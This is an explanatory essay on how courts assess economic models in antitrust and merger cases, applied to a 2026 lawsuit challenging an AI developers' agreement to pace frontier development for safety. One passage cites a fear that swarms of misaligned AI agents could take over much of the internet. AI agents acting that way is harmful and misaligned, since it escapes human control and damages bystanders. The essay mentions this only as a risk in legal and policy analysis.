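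The U.S. Supreme Court case *Leegin Creative Leather Products, Inc. v. PSKS, Inc.* (2007) arose because Leegin, a leather goods maker, refused to supply shops that discounted its products. One shop sued and won $1.2 million, which the trial court tripled. The jury never heard from Leegin's economist, because under the *per se* rule no benefit could have excused the policy.

The U.S. Supreme Court abolished the rule by five votes to four, largely because of an argument about free riding. A shop that pays for trained staff and good displays loses money if customers look at the goods there and then buy them from a discounter. A minimum price removes the discount, so shops have to compete on service. The Court cited respected economists, and both federal competition agencies recommended the change. But the American Antitrust Institute (2007), which campaigns for stricter enforcement, objected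 that there was no empirical evidence that such benefits were common or important.

The majority accepted that the evidence was limited. It decided only that future judges should examine the effects of minimum prices, so it didn't need to find that Leegin's policy had helped anyone.

Theory can also change what a plaintiff has to prove. American Express barred shops from steering customers towards cheaper cards, and Ohio and ten other states argued that this raised the fees shops paid. A card network serves two groups, shops and cardholders, and is more valuable to each when more of the other group use it. As Justia's *Ohio v. American Express Co* (2018) explains, a network that raises its price to one group therefore risks losing the other too. If the fee on a purchase rises by $1 and the cardholder gets another $1 in rewards, the shop pays more but the two sides together pay the same.

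The Supreme Court treated the two sides as one market, again by five votes to four. According to SCOTUSblog's *Divided court defines credit-card networks as single two-sided market*, the majority held that the states had not met their burden of proof, because higher fees for shops were not enough without evidence of harm across both sides. The economists Evans and Schmalensee (2019) think the outcome was right, because looking only at shops had hidden how weak the states' case was. Other scholars disagreed with how the Court used economics, and the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, describes a considerable debate.

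In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), a theory was enough to defeat a presumption of harm. A dentists' association had restricted its members' advertising of discounts and quality. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal competition agencies, condemned the restrictions after only a brief look at their effects. The association replied that the restrictions prevented misleading advertisements. Patients can't easily judge dental work, since a filling may fail because the dentist was careless or because the patient bit something hard.

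Five justices thought it plausible that the restrictions helped competition or had no effect on it, so they required a fuller inquiry. An appeals court then ruled that the FTC had not proved any harm and ended the case, so the association won without having to prove that its restrictions helped patients. A plausible theory therefore helps a party much more when the other side has the burden of proof.

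### Whether a claim makes economic sense

Judges also use economic theory to decide whether a case should go to trial. In *Matsushita v. Zenith Radio* (1986), American television makers accused Japanese firms of conspiring for about 20 years to drive them out of business by selling below cost. This strategy makes money only if the conspirators later recover their losses by charging monopoly prices.

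Suppose the defendants lost $10 million a year for 20 years and could otherwise have earned 10% a year on the money. They would then be $573 million behind and would need about $93 million a year in extra profit to catch up over the next ten years. In fact, the defendants showed no sign of reaching the stage where they could collect that profit, since Zenith and RCA, another American firm, still had the largest shares of the American market. The Supreme Court held that because the alleged plan made so little economic sense, the plaintiffs needed stronger evidence than usual to get to trial.

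Six years later, in *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the defendant relied too heavily on theory. Kodak had stopped selling parts for its copiers to independent repair firms. It argued that it couldn't overcharge for repairs, because buyers would choose another brand of copier. But buyers may not know what repairs will cost over a copier's lifetime, and those who already own one may find it expensive to switch. The repair firms had evidence that some customers were paying more for repairs. The Supreme Court let the case go to trial because it wanted evidence about this market, however convincing Kodak's theory was in general.

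Courts can reject a plausible economic theory after a trial if the market evidence doesn't support it. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the cigarette maker Liggett claimed that a larger rival had sold its own generics at a loss to force generic prices up and protect its profits on branded cigarettes. A jury agreed, but the Supreme Court ruled against Liggett. The plan required several cigarette companies to keep prices high without an explicit agreement, and the market had not behaved that way. For example, sales of generics kept growing. The Court described expert testimony as "a guide to interpreting market facts" and said it couldn't replace them.

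### What an expert has to show

Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), an American judge must decide whether an expert's testimony is reliable enough before a jury hears it. The Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether the expert's method can be or has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong results, and whether specialists generally accept it. The testimony must also "fit" the case, meaning that it must help answer a question the jury has to decide.

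The Court later told judges to exclude an opinion if the gap between it and the data was too large, and extended the test to experts who aren't scientists. Since December 2023, the federal rule on expert testimony has explicitly required whoever offers an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. These include sufficient facts and a reliable application of the method. The IADC, an association of defence lawyers, argues that some earlier rulings wrongly left juries to decide whether an expert had enough facts.

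*Concord Boat v. Brunswick* (2000) shows how a respectable model can fail. Boat builders claimed that Brunswick, which made boat engines, had used discounts to shut out its rivals. Their economist used a Cournot model, in which each firm chooses how much to produce given what the others produce. In this model, two firms with equally good products and equal costs each end up with half the market. The economist treated 50% as the largest share Brunswick could have had under fair competition, and calculated an overcharge on every engine sold while its share was higher.

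But Brunswick had already reached 75% before it introduced the discounts. Part of its later growth came from a rival's recall of a faulty engine and from a troubled joint venture between two competitors, and the model didn't separate the effects of these events from those of the discounts. Some builders also bought all their engines from Brunswick, although buying 80% from it was enough to get the full discount, which was odd if they wanted to escape its prices.

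The jury awarded exactly the damages the economist had calculated, which came to $133 million after tripling. The appeals court threw out the award, ruling that the jury should not have heard the economist's Cournot model because the model ignored facts about the engine market. The court did not object to Cournot models in general.

Judges still apply this kind of scrutiny. In *EcoFactor v. Google* (2025), a patent case, a federal appeals court ordered a new trial on damages because the expert's testimony about the royalty rate earlier licensees had accepted did not match their contracts.

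### Predicting the effects of a merger

A merger model has to predict effects that haven't happened yet. A simple first step is to calculate how much the merger would increase a firm's incentive to raise prices.

Suppose two firms each charge $100 and make $40 on every sale. When one raises its price, 20% of the customers it loses switch to the other. Before a merger, the firm that raises its price earns nothing from those customers, but after a merger, the combined firm recovers an average of 0.2 × $40 = $8 for every customer who leaves. This $8 is the upward pricing pressure, and dividing it by the price gives an index of 8%. The index measures the strength of the incentive to raise prices and does not predict an 8% increase.

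Economists use merger simulation to predict prices after a merger. They combine estimates of how customers respond to prices with a model of how firms compete, then solve for the new equilibrium. The predicted prices depend heavily on how demand changes as prices rise. In this example, the merger raises both firms' prices by 5% if demand follows a straight line, but by 20% if each 1% price increase always reduces sales by the same percentage. Both calculations hold costs and other firms' prices constant, and current prices and sales may fit either demand assumption equally well.

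The economist Craig Peters compared the fares predicted by simulations of five US airline mergers in the 1980s with the fares passengers paid afterwards. The predictions were often far off. Peters attributed much of the error to changes in costs or in how airlines competed, which the simulations had held fixed.

American agencies use simulations cautiously for this reason. Under their 2010 guidelines, they gave more weight to whether simulations consistently predicted large price increases than to any single figure. The 2023 guidelines replaced these, and the agencies kept them in force in February 2025. Under them, the agencies use models to gauge how much competition a merger would remove, but don't treat the results as exact forecasts. According to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*, by September 2026 the FTC had switched to challenging mergers only in federal court, so federal judges now play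 a larger part in testing its models.

### A bargaining model and its inputs

In *United States v. AT&T*, the Justice Department tried to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner. Time Warner owned Turner, whose television channels many distributors carried, and AT&T owned one of those distributors, DirecTV. If Turner withdrew its channels from another distributor, some viewers would switch to DirecTV, so after the merger AT&T would have less to lose from a failed negotiation. The government's economist, Carl Shapiro, modeled these negotiations using Nash bargaining, in which two sides split the gain from an agreement according to how well each would do without one.

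An example with made-up numbers, not Shapiro's, shows how such a model works. Suppose a distributor would lose 10% of its subscribers without Turner's channels, 30% of those would join DirecTV, and each would bring AT&T $40 a month. AT&T would then gain $1.20 a month from a blackout for every subscriber the distributor started with. If the two sides split gains equally, the merger would let Turner raise its fee by half of that, or 60 cents.

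The merger could also lower prices for DirecTV's own customers. If that saving came to 40 cents for each of the rival's subscribers, and the rival passed on the whole fee increase, consumers as a whole would lose 20 cents per rival subscriber. But if only 5% of subscribers would leave during a blackout, the fee would rise by 30 cents and consumers would gain 10 cents, so changing that one estimate changes whether the merger harms or benefits consumers.

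The trial judge, Richard Leon, ruled for AT&T in June 2018. According to Ordover, Sidak and Willig, he accepted that bargaining models can be useful in some merger cases and objected mainly to Shapiro's inputs. Shapiro's model also left out Turner's offer to let an arbitrator settle disputes with distributors for seven years and to keep its channels on the air during that time.

AT&T could also point to what happened when other distributors and channel owners merged or separated. Carlton, Israel and Shampine (2019) describe these events as a way to test the government's prediction. Dennis Carlton, AT&T's expert witness, had found no evidence that such mergers raised the price of programming. Past deals are useful evidence, but an effect of a few cents is easy to miss, and those companies may have operated under different conditions.

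On appeal, the U.S. Department of Justice (2018) argued that economists accept the principles of bargaining, and that AT&T had earlier used them to describe the television industry. This argument supported the type of model, but not the estimates used in it. The appeals court upheld Leon's decision in February 2019.

Judge Leon, who heard the case without a jury, admitted Shapiro's testimony but didn't find it convincing. Passing the *Daubert* test makes testimony based on a model admissible, but the court can still reject its conclusions.

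### Innovation and the standard of proof in Europe

The European Commission, which reviews large mergers in the European Union, has also used theory to predict effects on research. When Dow and DuPont planned to merge, both were developing pesticides. Suppose a new pesticide would cost 8 to develop and earn its developer 10, of which 4 would come from customers of the other company's products. Before the merger, the developer would go ahead, ignoring its rival's loss as firms in a patent race do. After the merger, those 4 would come from the merged company's own sales, so the pesticide would add only 6 and the company would drop the project.

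Vincenzo Denicolò and Michele Polo later showed that a merger can also increase innovation by letting the firms avoid duplicating each other's research. In addition to the theory, the Commission examined the merging companies' patents and overlapping research projects, and found plans to cut research spending. In March 2017 it approved the merger on condition that DuPont sell major parts of its pesticide business, including almost all of its global research organisation.

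In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the European Commission feared that a company dominant in drinks cartons would use that position to win customers for machines that made plastic bottles. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, required accurate, reliable and consistent evidence to support the conclusion, especially where a prediction depended on a long chain of cause and effect. If a prediction depends on three independent events, each with a 75% chance, the chance that all three happen is about 42%.

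A lower EU court annulled the European Commission's 2016 ban on a merger between two British mobile networks, O2 and Three, partly because the Commission had not shown a "strong probability" of significant harm. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that standard in *Commission v CK Telecoms UK Investments* (2023), holding that a particularly high standard of proof is inappropriate because merger analysis concerns the future. The Commission has to show that harm is more likely than not. According to the law firm VBB's *CK Telecoms* (2023), the standard is the same for every kind of merger, but a more complex theory may be less plausible. Chillin'Competition's *Case‑376/20 P, CK Telecoms* (2023) says the judgment did not depart from the earlier merger case *Tetra Laval*.

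The lower court had also faulted the Commission's price calculation for leaving out the cost savings that it thought every merger produced. The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that only some mergers save money and that the companies have to prove theirs will. It also found that the lower court had examined each item of evidence separately but had failed to weigh all of it together, as it was required to do.

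The O2-Three merger case went back to the lower court and was still there in June 2026. Crofts (2026), in *EU court explores need to rule on abandoned O2-Three merger in UK*, reports that the judges were considering whether they needed to rule, because the companies had abandoned the deal and Britain had left the EU.

On 7 December 2026, the European Commission adopted new merger guidelines, which apply to mergers notified after 1 January 2027. Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026) describes them as a loosening. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies* called the draft a "recalibration rather than a revolution". The guidelines include what Sky TG24's *Ue, adottate le linee guida su fusioni e acquisizioni* (2026) calls a shield for innovation. Companies can argue that a merger will increase investment,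 innovation or sustainability, even if the benefits take years to appear, but they will have to support these claims with concrete data, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB, küresel rekabette daha güçlü şirketler için birleşme kriterlerini yeniledi*.

### Four questions for a model

Courts assess economic models without a single checklist, but most disputes are about whether the assumptions fit the market, whether the inputs can be measured, whether the result holds under small changes to the model, and whether other evidence supports it. A judge could ask the same four questions about a race model.

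**Fit.** The Sedona Conference, an American legal institute, says the critical test of a model is whether it explains the aspects of an industry's performance that an expert is using it to predict. A model can pass without including every detail of the industry. The Cournot model in *Concord Boat* left out many things about boats that didn't matter. It failed because the economist was using it to predict Brunswick's market share, and it couldn't explain how Brunswick had won 75% of the market before the discounts began.

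When an expert chooses an input to make a model match the outcome it is meant to explain, that input provides no independent support for the model. Shapiro's inputs, such as the number of subscribers who would leave during a blackout, were at least measurable, so AT&T could challenge them with other estimates. An input that nobody has observed is much harder for judges to evaluate, which usually hurts the side with the burden of proof.

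A model can still be useful when its results vary widely with its assumptions, as long as they all support the same decision. In the merger simulation, prices rise whether the estimated increase is 5% or 20%, so the model is more useful for deciding whether to worry about the merger than for calculating damages. In the bargaining example, the estimates range from harm to benefit, so a judge would need to know which one was right.

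In November 2025, a federal judge rejected the FTC's claim that Meta had an illegal monopoly in social networking among friends and family, a market the FTC had defined to exclude TikTok and YouTube. Meta's expert had paid people to spend less time on Facebook or Instagram, and they spent much of the freed time on those two services. This was strong evidence because it came from what people did and didn't depend on the theory in dispute, whereas a second model built on the same assumptions as the first would have added very little.

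## Whether a race model could defend a safety agreement under antitrust law

Six days after Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the leading developers for agreeing to it. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei conceded that parts of the second are "legally challenging" and asked the American government for a "narrow waiver" to cover certain safety conversations.

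### The lawsuit and the exemption

The four subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in a federal court in California on 18 September. They want to represent every paying subscriber in the country. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less, and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis joined the agreement by endorsing Amodei's essay on the day it appeared.

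Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint cites only public statements and press reports, not internal documents, and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. Altman had said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption, and a day later its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages. They don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026), and American antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying.

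Congress could settle much of this by passing an exemption. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the 2026 negotiations. But when the subscribers sued, they could still state in their complaint that Congress had enacted no such exemption.

The Trump administration has been hostile to an antitrust exemption for AI companies. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want an exemption while lobbying for new regulations. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (a moat, in business, is whatever keeps competitors out) describes the companies as seeking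 a broad exemption from both Congress and regulators, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

Some critics accept the race argument but still oppose the exemption. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse but doubts that the industry should police itself. Karpf also notes that Anthropic is currently winning. A limit that slowed everyone equally would help preserve its lead. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

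Others think an exemption is unnecessary. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves companies more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed one, but many wanted guidance from the agencies, for example through business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan.

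By the end of November, Amodei was asking for more than a waiver. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. If a statute set the pace, developers would not need to agree on one or defend their agreement. Until then, companies that agree on a pace need a defence under existing law.

### A race model can help the plaintiffs

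Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it lets rivals independently make the same choice. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and that similar behaviour alone is not enough. Courts look for facts such as a company doing something that would have hurt it unless its rivals did the same.

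A race model may weaken the companies' defense. In the two-firm example with a 30% risk of disaster, a firm that expects its rival to be careful gains 0.6 by going fast. If both firms stayed careful anyway, a judge might well infer that they had made a deal. With a 50% risk, each firm does best to be careful if it expects the other to be, so public statements could be enough to make both careful without a deal.

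Defendants who use the prisoner's dilemma to explain why they need an agreement therefore also help to prove that they have one. They could instead cite Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the threat of a renewed race can sustain restraint without an agreement. But this requires each firm to see quickly when the other speeds up, and the defendants would have to show that they can.

### Five premises

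Suppose the plaintiffs do prove an agreement. The companies would first have to persuade the judge to apply the rule of reason instead of the *per se* rule. Their defence would then need five premises:

1. The developers are in a race of the kind the model describes.
2. The race makes them put in less safety effort than they would choose together.
3. This particular agreement would raise their safety effort.
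4. Competition law counts the resulting benefit.
5. No milder step would achieve it.

Gan's model fits the dispute better than most because it includes several frontier companies, a shared danger and a common rule on speed. But Gan describes the inputs as an illustrative scenario and chose the value of a head start to match an assumed racing speed, so that value gives the model no independent support in court.

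Fitting the model to the assumed speed determines only the product of two numbers: the prize's share of what the companies have at stake, and the effect of a head start on the chance of winning the prize. The value of each number is therefore a guess. Gan assumes that the prize is half of the stakes. If it is a quarter and a head start has the same effect as before, the companies put 8% of their computing power into research instead of 50%, and the risk of catastrophe is 49% instead of 75%. A common rule still lowers the risk to 6%, but an opposing expert could greatly change the size of the reduction by altering one number that nobody has measured.

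The companies' own documents could help here. Karpf mentions that Anthropic has been telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A statement like this is useful evidence because the company didn't make it to win an antitrust case. But the figure describes how much all AI companies together might earn, and a race model requires an estimate of how much more the first company would earn than the second.

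Race models alone can't establish that competition reduces safety effort, because most assume that precautions slow developers down, and Gan's holds safety research fixed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the danger is low, there is no shortfall in safety effort for an agreement to correct. Other evidence is also mixed. Biologists and vehicle inspectors cut corners under competition, but nuclear operators apparently did not.

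Amodei's second essay would help the plaintiffs. He says rivals become interested in Anthropic's safety practices once they lose recruits over them, and that such effects are very strong. This is close to the Sherman Act's presumption that competition improves safety. He also writes that commercial competition causes a real race to the bottom. Both claims could be true, because recruits can see whether a company publishes its risk reports but can't easily see whether it cut a test from six weeks to two. The defence would have to say which precautions competition erodes and produce records to show it.

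Slowing down helps only if developers use the time to make AI safer. In Gan's model, a delay without any safety learning only adds danger. Amodei says that pacing must not be "an empty exercise" and argues that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. A court would look for that research in the agreement. If the agreement slowed development without committing developers to safety work, the model's prediction of greater safety would not apply to it.

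Courts count lower prices, better quality and more innovation as benefits of an agreement. Safety for paying customers may qualify as quality, but after *Professional Engineers* a judge could refuse to weigh lost competition against protection for the general public. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce article thinks the case arguably rules out such weighing.

Even if the companies prove a benefit, the plaintiffs can win by showing that a substantially less restrictive measure would achieve the same benefit. Their first example would probably be outside evaluators, which Anthropic adopted without requiring anything of its rivals.

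### Two agreements to pollute more

The third premise failed badly in the car industry. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The complaint alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and fitting pollution controls, and had agreed that no company would fit a new device before the others did. It also alleged that they agreed to tell California they couldn't have exhaust controls ready before the 1967 models. After California approved devices from independent manufacturers in 1964, the carmakers fitted their own to the 1966 models.

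The companies settled within the year without admitting guilt. The settlement, a consent decree that a court could enforce, barred them from restraining each other's work on pollution controls. Since there was no trial, no judge ruled on whether the cooperation had any benefits.

A made-up example shows why carmakers might want such an agreement. Suppose two carmakers each earn 10. Fitting a cleaner engine costs a carmaker 1, and if only one fits it, that carmaker also takes 3 from its rival. It then earns 12 and the rival earns 7. If both fit it, each earns 9. Each carmaker earns more by fitting the engine whatever the other does, but if they agreed not to, each would earn 10 instead of 9.

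This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the dangerous AI race, except that here competition reduces pollution and the agreement increases it. The effects differ because of who is harmed. Smog harmed the people of Los Angeles but did little damage to the carmakers' profits, so the carmakers jointly benefited from taking less care. In most AI race models, a disaster ruins the developers too, so they jointly benefit from taking more care.

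Developers would bear only part of the loss from real AI dangers. Amodei fears that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most of that damage would fall on other people unless courts made the developer pay. Developers who maximised their joint profit might take more care than they do in a race but still far too little, or they might agree to drop precautions that protect only strangers. Assuming in a race model that developers would share the whole loss doesn't rule out either outcome in practice.

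In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler for more than five years to avoid competing to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. All three had technology that cleaned the exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. They discussed it at technical meetings and agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks. Daimler wasn't fined because it had reported the cartel. This was the first cartel the Commission had found that concerned only technical development, without fixing prices or dividing up customers.

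The Commission objected to only some of the cooperation. For example, it told the companies that they could standardise the AdBlue filler neck and discuss quality standards for the fluid, neither of which stopped anyone from building a cleaner car.

An AI safety agreement should therefore set a minimum and leave each developer free to exceed it. That freedom also matters to regulators, who can require a safeguard from everybody once one company has shown that it works, much as California could once independent manufacturers had working devices. Regulators would lose that early evidence if developers promised to introduce new safeguards only at the same time. Pacing would remain a problem even with a well-written safety minimum, because it caps the capabilities that the subscribers in *Buist* are paying for.

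### Why a cartel could use the same model

A cartel aims for the joint-profit benchmark. Suppose the two firms from the first worked example face no danger, but each must spend an extra 1 on chips and salaries to go fast. The table compares this race with one in which speed costs nothing but a fast winner has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

| Expected payoff | No danger, speed costs 1 | 20% danger, speed is free |
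|---|---|---|
| Each firm, both slow | 5 | 5 |
| The fast firm, rival slow | 7 | 6.4 |
| The slow firm, rival fast | 2 | 2 |
| Each firm, both fast | 4 | 4 |

Both games are prisoner's dilemmas, and in both an agreement to slow down raises each firm's payoff from 4 to 5. Suppose, as before, that consumers gain 6 when both firms go fast and nothing goes wrong. Without the danger, the agreement is simply a cartel, in which the firms together gain 2 and consumers lose 6. With the danger, the firms still gain 2, but consumers lose 4.8 on average and bystanders are spared a 20% chance of a loss *D*. Society gains if *D* is more than 14.

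Proving that the firms would be better off if they cooperated therefore does not help the defence. A judge needs to know how dangerous faster development is, who would be harmed and what customers lose by waiting. Amodei has written that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which would count against the defence on the last point.

Gan acknowledges that the model has no prices or demand, so it can't show whether a common rule leaves customers better off. Gan thinks the model supports treating limits on research differently from agreements on price or output, but adds that it doesn't prove an exemption would be harmless. The plaintiffs would dispute even that distinction, because better AI models are much of what AI companies sell.

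### The precedent of joint research

Economists have a respected model in which cooperation between rivals can help customers. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988), Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin studied two firms that do research to lower their costs and then compete to sell the same product. Part of each firm's research leaks to its rival, so if a firm cuts its own cost by 1, its rival's cost falls by β, a number between 0 and 1.

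With a simple straight-line demand curve, that cut raises the firm's own output in proportion to 2 − β. It changes the rival's output in proportion to 2β − 1, which is negative when little leaks out. A firm deciding alone considers only the first effect. Firms deciding together consider the sum of the two, which is 1 + β. They therefore do more research together than separately if 1 + β is greater than 2 − β, which means

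β > ½

For example, suppose the price is 150 minus total output, each unit costs 60 to make before any research, and cutting that cost by *x* requires spending *x*² on research. The firms choose their research separately or jointly, but either way they compete in selling the product.

| Share of research that leaks | Each firm's own cost cut, chosen separately | Chosen jointly | Price, research chosen separately | Research chosen jointly |
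|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23.7 | 14.3 | 71 | 79 |
| 80% | 15.8 | 28.1 | 71 | 56 |

This model would be more useful in court than most race models because it includes customers and shows when cooperation would harm them. The answer depends on the strength of leakage, which an expert can try to measure. With strong leakage, cooperation lowers the price by 15. With weak leakage, cooperating firms cut research to avoid taking business from each other, and the price rises by 8.

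Published safety research resembles the 80% case, because rivals can use most of it. Secret capabilities research resembles the 20% case, in which a joint decision means less research and worse terms for customers. The model therefore supports a shared safety laboratory much better than it supports a limit on development speed. To defend such a limit, the companies would need a model in which danger grows with speed, which d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model does not include.

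American law makes a similar distinction. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress later extended to joint production and standards bodies, guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason. Ventures that notify the agencies are also liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. The Act predates the 1988 paper by four years, so the paper can't have influenced Congress's decision. The Act is still the best precedent for accepting this kind of argument, because Congress decided that cooperation among rivals deserved better treatment where it was likely to produce more research.

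The Act would probably cover a joint laboratory for testing AI models. It would not cover most pacing agreements, because its definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect secrets they have shared. The Act's extension to standards bodies protects the organisation that writes a standard, but not the companies that take part, so the signatories of the White House accord can't assume that the Act protects them when they meet to set safety standards.

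### What evidence would make a race model usable

A race model needs much less support if it is used to persuade an agency or Congress that pacing deserves a closer look than if it is used to win at trial. Existing models may already be good enough for persuading policymakers. The most important number still missing for a trial is the value of a head start.

Recent delays could help to measure how much business a company loses to rivals when it slows down. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic postponed its training run, and each delay gave rivals some extra time. An expert could estimate how many customers and how much revenue each company lost to rivals, and compare this with the losses after delays unrelated to safety, such as a late delivery of chips. The comparison matters because a company may choose to be careful when it has little to lose, so safety delays alone could understate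 the loss. If few customers left in either case, that would be evidence against the first premise.

The best evidence for the second premise would be developers' dated test records, together with what managers wrote when they changed a testing plan. A message shortening a test because a competitor was about to launch would be stronger evidence than another game-theoretic model. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could keep these records. They could also estimate the danger, so that the court wouldn't have to rely on defendants who want to slow down or plaintiffs who want faster products.

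The estimates needn't be exact. In the two-firm example without the cost of speed, if a fast winner causes a disaster with probability *q*, slowing down together is better for society when

*D* > 6/*q* − 16

With a prize of 10, the calculation favours the agreement only if the harm to bystanders is more than 4 when *q* is 30%, 44 when it is 10%, and 584 when it is 1%. Suppose one side's expert put the risk at 1% and the other's put it at 30%, but both accepted that a disaster would do bystanders harm worth at least 100 times the prize. Their disagreement wouldn't matter, because both estimates would favour the agreement. If they accepted only that the harm would be at least twice the prize, the judge would have to decide who was right about the risk. Either way, the calculation helps the defence only if the court will count harm to bystanders.

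The agreement's terms would also be evidence of its purpose. A court could more easily believe that the purpose was safety if the agreement tied each limit to a specific danger, let any developer be more careful than the rest, kept prices and product plans out of the discussions, and expired once the safety work was done. The companies should also say beforehand what they expect to happen, such as longer tests and fewer serious failures. If, a year later, test length had not increased and subscription prices had gone up, the evidence would fit the subscribers' model better than the companies'.
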